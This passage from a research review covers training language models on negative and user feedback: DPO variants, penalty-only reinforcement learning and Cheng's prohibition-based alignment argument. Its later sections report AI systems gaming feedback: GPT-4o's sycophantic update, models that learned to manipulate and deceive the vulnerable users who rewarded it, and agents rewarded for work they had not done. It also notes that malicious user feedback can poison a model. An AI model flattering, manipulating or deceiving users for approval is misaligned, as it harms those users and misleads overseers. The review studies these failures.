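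Afanasyev and Iov had better results with an anchor. Their method, SLIME, combines the anchor with a floor that discourages very low probabilities for tokens in rejected answers. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Gemma3-4B scored 6.15 when trained with SLIME and 5.15 when trained with DPO. SLIME scored 5.21 without the anchor and 5.74 without the floor. The anchor accounted for most of the improvement in this test, perhaps because SLIME gives it only a tenth of the weight of its main ranking term. These results come from SLIME's developers, who used models of three to four billion parameters and one fixed random seed. DPO did better than SLIME in one of their six comparisons.

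An anchor can also fail completely. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained 17 base models to rank answers by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Fourteen collapsed into repeating one token or forms of the same word. One version of Llama-2-7B picked the best answer in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but when it wrote its own answers, nearly all of them repeated the meaningless token "textt".

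Squeezing towards likely tokens can't explain this, because the original model gave "textt" a very low probability. Li and colleagues found that training had added almost the same shift to the model's internal state for preferred and rejected answers. In the collapsed models they examined, this shift lowered the scores of both by 15 to 65 log units per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so a loss based on the gap does little to prevent the shift. Adding the shift to an untrained model caused the same collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not, which is strong evidence that the shift caused the collapse.

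Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answer did not prevent the collapse. Standard DPO did not collapse in these tests, even with three times the usual amount of training, but it produced a weaker shift of the same kind.

### Weighting the tokens

A rejected answer is rarely wrong throughout. If a model adds up a bill correctly and then names the wrong currency, DPO penalises the arithmetic along with the mistake. The same credit assignment problem arises when a robot learns from a recording labelled "failure".

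GAW-PO, a method by Dutulescu and colleagues, gives each token in the rejected answer its own weight. Before training, it calculates how the model's parameters would change to make each rejected token more likely. It then compares this change with the changes that would make the preferred answer, and preferred answers in general, more likely. If the changes point in similar directions, penalising the token would probably make preferred answers less likely too, so the token gets a low weight. The weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73, compared with 1 for every token in standard DPO.

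On the same 11 tests, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over three runs, compared with 41.02 for DPO. Two tests, one of reasoning and one of coding, account for nearly three quarters of the gain. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.76, below both DPO and the model before preference training. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse than GAW-PO's weights, so the improvement doesn't come only from a smaller penalty.

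GAW-PO's advantage was much larger when Dutulescu and colleagues lowered β to let the model move further from the reference model. With β at 0.002, standard DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO rose to 47.82, above the best DPO result at any setting they tried. This supports the idea that DPO becomes unstable partly because it penalises the good parts of bad answers. As with the other remedies, though, the method's developers made the comparison themselves. Calculating the weights also took 63 hours of GPU time, compared with about 40 for a training run.

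## Can an agent learn from negative feedback alone?

DPO always trains on a preferred answer as well as a rejected one. A rejection alone rules out one answer without showing which of the others is right, so an agent that then picks the right one must have learned it from another source.

One source of good answers is the agent's existing behavior. In the wet-rug example, the language model recommends blotting (A) 60% of the time, vacuuming (B) 30% and scrubbing (C) 10%. If it stops recommending scrubbing and changes nothing else, all of its answers will be good, even though nobody has shown it a good one. A model that always recommends scrubbing has no good answers to shift to.

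### Keeping what is left

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, turns this idea into a training objective. Training adjusts the new model π to make the following quantity as large as possible:

α × (average of log π(y|x) over accepted answers) − (1 − α) × (average of log π(y|x) over rejected answers) − β × KL(π_ref, π).

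The first term makes accepted answers more likely, and the second makes rejected ones less likely. The third keeps the new model close to the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_ref/π) over answers drawn from the reference model, so it is large if the new model has almost stopped giving answers that the reference model often gives. The answers don't have to come in pairs, so a developer who has only thumbs-downs can set α to 0, which removes the first term.

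The objective comes from a simple target, the reference model with its bad answers removed. In the wet-rug example, the target is 67% A, 33% B and no C. If the reference model writes many answers and people accept every A and B, two thirds of the accepted answers will be A and one third B. A model can reach the target just by copying these accepted answers, so accept-only training doesn't need the third term.

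The rejected answers are all C, so they contain no information about how good or how common A and B are. The reference model contains their proportions, and the third term of the objective brings these into training. Learning from rejections therefore requires that term.

In the derivation, β is one divided by the share of the reference model's answers that are bad, which in this example is 1/0.1, or 10. The best possible model then matches the target exactly. If β is 20, the best model still gives C 5% of the time. If β is below 10, there is no best model, because training can always improve the objective by making C less likely. Without the third term, the squeezing effect would also lower B's probability, which the target raises.

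If every answer is bad, β is 1 in the derivation, and the second and third terms cancel. The objective then doesn't favour any answer over another, so rejections alone can't improve a model that has no good answers to keep.

### What rejections achieved

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared accept-only, reject-only and combined training. In simulated tasks such as making a humanoid walk, the agent proposed four actions in each situation. A program accepted the two with the highest estimated value and rejected the other two. Reject-only training performed well only when β was above about 1. Since the program rejected half of the actions, the derivation suggests a β of 2, which is also the value the researchers normally used for reject-only training. Accept-only training was insensitive to β.

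In these tasks, "rejected" meant worse than the agent's other proposals, so the agent could keep the better two of four actions even if all four were poor. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also updated the reference model regularly, so each round removed the worse half of the agent's current behavior. A person who marks every attempt by a beginner as "bad" gives much less information, because the labels don't show which attempts were better.

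The researchers also tried training on a fixed batch of recordings of a simulated robot arm stacking blocks. A program labelled the actions in the first 40,000 of 140,000 recorded attempts as good or bad. Imitating all the recordings earned a reward of 24, and learning only from the actions labelled good earned 27. Imitating everything while training against the actions labelled bad earned 77, and adding the good labels raised this to 93. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the data to make the effect strong. The reward of 77 also doesn't show the effect of negative feedback alone, because the imitated recordings contained plenty of good behaviour.

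In a test with the language model Gemma 2B, a reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the program accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two. The model learned whether it was trained on the accepted answers, the rejected answers or both, and it learned fastest with both. The combined version was also the quickest to exploit the reward model, and GPT-4, a separate judge, rated its answers lower later in training. Human judgements entered the experiment only through the comparisons used to train the reward model.

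### Penalising only wrong mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test because a program can check the final answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a model attempted each of 7,500 training problems eight times per round. One version of the training only penalised wrong answers, and another only rewarded right ones. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, used both signals.

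The researchers then measured how many new problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
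| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained only with penalties scored close to those trained with the standard methods. With 256 attempts, it scored at least as high as every other version on both tests. But the model had solved 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts before any training, and penalties left that figure unchanged. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems. Training mostly made the model answer correctly more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

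Rewarding right answers concentrated probability on solutions the model already found, at the expense of others that might also have worked. The model's answers quickly became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. Penalties left the variety almost unchanged. Both versions learned in rounds from the model's own answers, so timing doesn't explain the difference.

Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, suggest even more clearly that penalties brought out an ability the model already had. The researchers switched off its "thinking" mode, used for long reasoning, during training and testing. After penalty-only training, the model solved 94.0% of MATH problems in one attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. The original model already solved 94.5% with thinking switched on. Training with rewards alone didn't improve the model, and made it worse on two of the three tests.

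Zhu and colleagues got better results without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues had found that penalty essential for learning from rejections. One possible reason is that a model that solves a mathematics problem every time has no wrong answers left to penalise, whereas the program in the control tasks always rejected half of the actions. Even so, performance declined noticeably when training only on penalties for wrong answers continued for hundreds of steps. Adding rewards at a tenth of the weight of these penalties avoided the decline and matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt.

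These experiments used feedback from a checker rather than people, so they are not evidence about learning human preferences. The model never trained on a correct solution, but the checker needed the correct final answers to identify the wrong ones.

### When the model is weak at the task

If penalties work by bringing out existing abilities, they should help less where those abilities are missing. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics and logic puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Penalty-only training helped mainly on tasks that the model was already good at. On harder tasks it didn't produce substantial learning, although ordinary training with both rewards and penalties still worked. Penalty-only training kept the model's answers varied even where it didn't make them more accurate.

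Their experiments with unreliable rewards raise another doubt about results from Qwen models on mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, they obtained these percentages:

| Model | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |

Random rewards gave Qwen more than half the gain that correct rewards did, even though they contain no information about which answers are right. An improvement after penalty-only training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned much from the particular answers it was penalised for. Zhu and colleagues used a different version of Qwen2.5, but they tested only Qwen models, which they list as a limitation.

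Qwen2.5-7B may also have seen some of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't think this explains the results, because random rewards also helped Qwen on a group of puzzles that showed no sign of leakage.

### When only the rejections are reliable

Penalty-only training has a more practical advantage where a checker can detect failure but can't confirm success. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked this using answers from Qwen3-4B. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 21% of those that passed. On another benchmark, TACO, 64.5% of the programs that passed were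 wrong, so rewarding every pass would often reward faulty code.

Their method therefore trains only against answers that fail. The penalty shrinks as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The method also multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. If six of eight attempts pass, the two failures each get a weight of 0.75. If only one passes, the weight is 0.125. If none pass, the weight is zero, because the failures alone don't show which answers should become more likely.

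On average across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 46.9% of problems within 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after this method. The corresponding figures for the larger Qwen3-8B were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. The combination of penalties and small rewards that Zhu and colleagues recommend came second for both models, which is useful support for it because the result comes from a rival team.

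The number of passes determines how strongly the method penalises failures, so it doesn't learn from negative feedback alone. Measuring success within 16 attempts also favours methods that keep a model's answers varied. Xu and colleagues make a good case for not trusting passes, but these scores don't show how often the model's first answer is right.

False passes may also do less harm than their argument suggests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to a checker for programming tasks. When the checker rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, the trained model's best average test score was 0.896. With the two error rates swapped, it was 0.878. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper concludes that such differences don't show that avoiding one kind of error is generally better than avoiding the other. A shortcut that reliably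 passes weak tests could still do more harm than scattered errors, because a model can learn to use it.

### Which wrong answers teach most?

A model soon learns to avoid obvious mistakes, so more examples of them may add little. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce more convincing mistakes. The researchers trained a separate model to reach wrong answers through reasoning that looked sound, using other models to judge the quality of the reasoning. They paired these wrong solutions with correct ones and used the pairs in DPO to train models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

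The gains were small. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.1 to 45.6, Qwen2.5-3B from 36.7 to 37.4 and Llama-3.1-8B from 28.0 to 28.3. (The paper's averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.) Qwen2.5-7B's relative gain was about 1.2%, less than the 2.03% in the abstract. But training on ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse, and Qwen2.5-3B fell to 32.3. Whether this kind of training helps can therefore depend on which wrong answers are used.

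These results seem to conflict with the finding that DPO can backfire when the preferred and rejected answers are too similar, but in that case both answers were refusals. The convincing wrong solutions resembled correct ones in style and apparent quality but reached different conclusions, usually because they relied on a false fact or a misapplied theorem. That difference may be enough for DPO to learn from.

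Di and colleagues also showed how much false rejections can hurt performance. Starting from the original Qwen2.5-7B, their method raised the average on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 34.5. When they stopped requiring that the solutions treated as wrong actually be wrong, the average fell to 27.0. All of these experiments included correct answers, so they show which negative examples are useful, but not whether negative examples alone are enough.

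### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) uses results like those of Zhu and colleagues to support a much broader claim. Cheng argues that AI developers should concentrate on learning what people reject instead of what they prefer. The argument has three steps:

1. Which of two answers is better depends on accuracy, tone, level of detail, the user's expertise and much else, and these factors affect one another. No finite set of comparisons can capture all of this, so models learn shortcuts such as agreeing with the user.
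2. Errors are separate and checkable. "Paris is the capital of Germany" is wrong whoever asks, and developers can list forbidden acts such as writing malware.
3. Each prohibition rules out some answers, and later prohibitions never bring them back. After enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable.

Cheng compares this with the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it. The paper contains no experiments. Cheng proposes testing whether more capable models give shorter, denser answers and flatter users less, but a positive result wouldn't show what the models had learned, since a model could write concisely because it has learned either what to leave out or what a good answer looks like.

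The third step is the weakest because prohibitions shrink the set of permitted answers, but the set that remains may not be good, or even small. Someone who rules out the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on will always have infinitely many left. Cheng's examples of prohibitions include writing malware, fabricating citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts. A model that answers every question with "I can't help with that" violates none of them, just as the cup robot can avoid every intervention by staying at the front door.

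A list that forbids only actions lets the robot do nothing, so the owner could also forbid inaction, with a rule such as "don't leave the cup at the door". The robot can't obey both this rule and "don't cross the rug" when the rug blocks the only route, which contradicts Cheng's other claim, that prohibitions don't conflict. To choose between the rules, the robot has to know the owner's preference about which matters more.

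Many prohibitions also depend on context. Giving a stranger someone's home address can be a serious breach of privacy, but reading it back to the person who lives there usually isn't. The comparison with Popper doesn't help here, because a thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong with one answer, whereas a counterexample in Popper's sense refutes a general claim that somebody has already stated.

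The experiments on penalties support only part of the argument. Xu and colleagues found that rejections can be much more reliable than passes, as Cheng would expect. When they had Qwen3-4B look for errors in its own answers to olympiad problems, 95.8% of its rejections were correct, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong answers. People or programs may recognise some errors with confidence and still be far from able to list them all. The mathematics results also depended heavily on what the models could already do, so they don't show that prohibitions are sufficient in general.

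Cheng's main practical example is Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Cheng calls its written principles primarily negative and credits them with making Claude less prone to flattery. But Cheng also says the model uses the principles to criticise and then revise its answers. A revised answer shows what to write instead, so the method resembles correction more than pure prohibition. Models from different companies also differ in many other ways, so comparing how much they flatter users can't isolate the effect of negative principles.

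Cheng concedes that prohibitions are not enough for everything, since helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone "are inherently positive and may resist negative specification". The paper therefore recommends prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and positive preferences for the rest. This position is more plausible than the paper's title suggests, but much of what an agent must learn still depends on positive preferences.

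## What happens when users give the feedback, round after round?

Most of the feedback described so far came from programs, or from people researchers had asked for it. People who use a deployed assistant usually just want a recipe or a working spreadsheet, but they show what they think of its answers along the way. They may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, complain, rephrase the request, edit the answer before using it, interrupt the assistant or leave.

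These signals are as ambiguous as the ones the cup robot gets. An interruption is like pressing the off switch, and an abandoned session is like silence. A user who leaves without comment may have given up, or may have found what she needed in the first line of the answer.

The effect of feedback also depends on where the developer sends it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Her complaint can go to three places:

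- The current conversation. The model reads the complaint and revises the recipe, but its parameters stay the same and the effect ends with the conversation.
- A memory. The assistant saves a note that this user wants vegan food and reads it in later conversations with her.
- The training data. The developer retrains the model, which may then give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

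The complaint is useful in the conversation and in the memory, but misleading as training data for everyone.

### What users' reactions contain

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS, people mostly tried out and compared models. In WildChat, they used GPT models for everyday tasks for free and agreed to share the logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common and made up more than half of the messages in later turns. Most of it was negative: users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to fix it or asked for missing information.

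Praise was rare and sometimes rewarded unsafe behaviour. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to jailbreak the model (get it to break its safety rules), and users praised it for complying. A developer who trained on all the praise would reinforce some of the behaviour that safety training is supposed to remove.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests, either from scratch or after reading the user's complaint, and trained two smaller models on the results. They also tried KTO, which used only the sign of each reaction. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. These are the results of training on WildChat:

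| Training | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers in random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

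Reading the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones. Most of the improvement on WildBench came from copying a stronger model, and random conversations worked best for that. KTO didn't involve copying a stronger model, so its low scores don't show that it is useless to know whether a reaction was positive or negative.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already say what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows these requests less closely. In the pasta example, training on an answer revised to address the later complaint could teach the model to respond to "give me a pasta recipe" with a vegan recipe.

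Some of the noise also came from GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to detect feedback. By their own labels, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### Do complaints tell a model anything new?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be of much use. They took answers to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with different amounts of help. The table shows how often the revision fixed the planted error, as a percentage:

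| Reviser | No feedback | Told that something is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |

Even a bare "that's wrong" helped, but an explanation helped more and a correction helped most. The weaker model gained more because it could find fewer errors by itself.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Qwen3-8B resolved 26% of them without seeing the complaint and 53% after reading it. Gemini 3 Flash went from 70% to 89%. These figures are less reliable than those for planted errors. An AI judge decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The test also favors revisions written in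 response to the complaint, because it measures whether they satisfy that complaint.

A strong AI judge then compared pairs of revisions without seeing the feedback. In cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 55% for Gemini 3 Flash when the errors were planted. With real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judge tends to miss the same errors as the reviser. A complaint about such an error is especially valuable because the model couldn't have found the error by itself, but an AI judge is also least likely to prefer the revision that fixes it.

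The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model revise one answer, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on thousands of complaints improves a model. A complaint can help a model revise an answer for one user and still be a poor guide to what other users want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept only 47.9%.

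Don-Yehiya and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about why answers written with feedback did badly in Liu and colleagues' comparisons. Judge bias could explain part of the poor results, and the benchmarks also relied on an AI judge. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on feedback. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but confirming this would require a fairer judge.

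### Learning from comments instead of scores

KTO reduces a comment to "good" or "bad", and other methods reduce it to a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8. Their method keeps the words. It has two stages:

1. The model answers questions, and each answer gets a comment. The program then trains the model to produce each answer when it sees the question together with the comment that the answer received.
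2. The program gives the model new questions together with a favourable comment, such as "accurate and clear". The model writes an answer to match, the answer gets a new comment, and training continues on the answer and its new comment.

If the first stage works perfectly, the probability of answer y to question x, given comment c, is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × P(c|x, y),

where π_ref is the original model and P(c|x, y) is the chance that the answer would receive that comment. Take the wet-rug question again, where the model recommends blotting 60% of the time, vacuuming 30% and scrubbing 10%. Suppose "this worked well" follows half of the recommendations to blot or vacuum and 5% of the recommendations to scrub. If a developer then asks for an answer that would earn "this worked well", the probabilities become 66%, 33% and 1%.

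Scrubbing almost disappears, although training never directly lowered its probability. The model learned from the bad answer through ordinary supervised training, as an example of what people criticise. This avoids the reversed loss that causes the squeezing effect.

Luo and colleagues tested this method on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on five tests was 27.0% before training, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, which trained on numerical scores from the same source, reached 38.4%. Most of the gain came from the repeated rounds in the second stage, when the model received new comments on its latest answers.

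The model had clearly learned what the comments meant. On a set of 500 problems, it got 68.5% right when prompted for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when prompted for one that would earn harsh criticism.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, wrote all the comments. In a separate comparison, comments in the loose style of ordinary users led to 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Real users may be vaguer still, or wrong. The method also relied on scores more than its title implies, because the researchers kept only problems that the model solved some of the time and used numerical scores to choose the favourable comments.

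Repeated rounds of feedback also made training unstable. When favourable comments praised short answers, the model wrote shorter ones, which earned more praise for being short. The answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed comments about length.

### When politeness becomes a lesson

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models that learned from their own work every night for weeks or months. In the main experiments, Qwen3-0.6B attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. A judge chose which attempts the model should learn from, and a program trained a small set of added parameters on them overnight. The model then took a test on 50 other shopping tasks, with scores from 0 to 100.

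Before training, the model scored about 13. When the judge had access to the true outcome of each purchase, the score passed 60 within a week and stayed above 60. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In a year-long version, where the model also read the user's words before judging, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model do the judging. It read only the user's side of the conversation and did not change during the experiment. The simulated users reacted much as people do, including being polite about failures. One asked for loafers, got nothing and left with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me!", a reaction to which the judge gave the top score.

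Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, when the model learned from one to three such failures. In those runs, it learned to leave the shop without buying anything. With so few lessons, a single bad one could dominate the training, and the model's later failures then led to more bad lessons.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of the five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by the model that learned from true outcomes. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were still successes. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the model with true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline.

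The second setting was customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed a booking in the database. They often sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. Over 30 days, the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 23% to 4%.

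Learning from the true outcomes didn't fully solve this, because the success rate still fell, to 13%. About three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks, which the model already did relatively well, and it got worse at the other tasks.

The models were tiny, every user was simulated, and the model learned little in the shop beyond completing a purchase. The results are still good evidence that a few misread reactions can ruin a model that learns without supervision. They also show that interpreting reactions more accurately can't recover information the user never had.

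### The GPT-4o episode

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

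The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI still says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that adding the signal, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.69. If the same ratings make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.64.

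OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had helped train the model, so a bias in that signal could affect both its training and its approval.

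How much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment separating these causes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Targeting the users who reward it

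Flattery works on many people at once, but a model can also learn to treat some users differently. Williams and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, with another model taking the user's point of view and rating each reply on a ten-point scale. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behavior.

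They did so even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable. To see why, suppose an honest reply earns 7 points from everyone, while a manipulative one earns 10 from vulnerable users and 3 from the rest. A model that manipulates everyone averages 3.1, so training discourages it. A model that recognises the vulnerable 2% and manipulates only them averages 7.06, slightly more than the 7 it would earn for being honest with everyone. A developer watching the average rating would hardly notice the difference.

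Micah Carroll, one of the researchers, explains in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that training for positive feedback rewards any way of getting it. The developer only wanted users to be satisfied, but tricking them was one way to get the same signal.

The experiments used 2024 models and users whom the researchers had made exploitable, so they show that this kind of training can produce manipulation but not how often it happens in deployed products. Later work with people supports the part of the concern that users may not notice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that a participant chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Those advisers were given their objective rather than learning it from feedback,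 but training on those ratings would still have reinforced their behavior.

Users can manipulate a model too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to other users.

### A reward that nobody wrote down

Users can influence the next model without rating any answers. They publish the answers they like and discard the rest, and developers later train new models on text from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that GPT-3.5's training data included text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

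They prove that this selection amounts to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of log π(y|x) and averages the results. Suppose a model gives ten answers and users keep three. If a kept answer has a reward of 1 and a discarded one has a reward of 0, the seven discarded answers drop out of the average. What remains points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the three kept answers. (For answers from older models, the equivalent reward also depends on how likely the current model is to give them.)

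Discarded answers get 0 rather than −1, so selection favours the answers users keep but doesn't explicitly penalise any. Selection still has a reward function, although nobody wrote it down or checked it against the developer's aims.

Corrêa and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B 1,000 problems in each of three planning domains. They used a program to keep the correct solutions, preferring shorter plans, and trained the next generation of the model on them. After five generations, the model solved nearly three times as many problems as the original in two domains and five times as many in the third. It also found longer plans, so it had learned more than how to format its answers. The researchers tested the model on the same problems that supplied its training data because they wanted to know how far a model could improve from its own solutions.

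Unlike the program, which checked whether plans were correct, users usually don't know which ones are. They also share answers for being funny, flattering or outrageous, and each of these reasons adds something different to the hidden reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could work against safety training and that biases in the selection could build up over generations. Their experiments establish the mechanism but don't measure what real users' choices reward.

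### Safeguards

One safeguard is to learn only from clear verdicts. Kongsilp tested both versions of the judge on the same recorded reactions. The older one misclassified 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, while the improved one misclassified 1.0%. However, the improved version recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. The comparison also makes the new version look better than it is, because its labelling guide contained a sentence almost identical to the loafer customer's farewell.

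A developer can also discard feedback that reflects one person's taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter for this, and a human annotator who checked it agreed with 86.1% of its decisions, but the researchers did not test whether filtered feedback trains a better model. Filtering out harmful answers is riskier. Williams and colleagues had a second model veto problematic conversations during training, and in some cases this led to subtler manipulation that was harder to detect.

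Developers can combine users' reactions with signals that don't depend on pleasing them. OpenAI's account supports this, since its older reward signal seems to have limited sycophancy until the update diluted it. Kongsilp recommends adding verified outcomes and balancing them across tasks. He also suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, since a customer who politely thanks the agent will still return the wrong shoes. None of these proposals has been tested in a long experiment. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should expose advice that turns out badly but may not expose flattery that users continue to enjoy.

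The remaining safeguard is to test every new version before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. In this case the testers noticed a problem that the measurements missed, but one case doesn't show how often testers would object to a harmless update.

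Targeted manipulation is harder to test for, because the model behaves normally with most users. Williams and colleagues say that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity may miss it, so a test would have to include vulnerable users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative methods separately from how much it changes what people believe and do. Both measurements are necessary, because a study of 10,101 people, cited in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found that a model's tendency to manipulate doesn't reliably predict whether the manipulation succeeds.

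When training is repeated, developers also need to compare each new version with a fixed standard, not just with the previous version. If each version is only slightly more flattering than the last, each could pass a comparison with the one before it even as the flattery adds up.

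## How should an agent combine several kinds of feedback?

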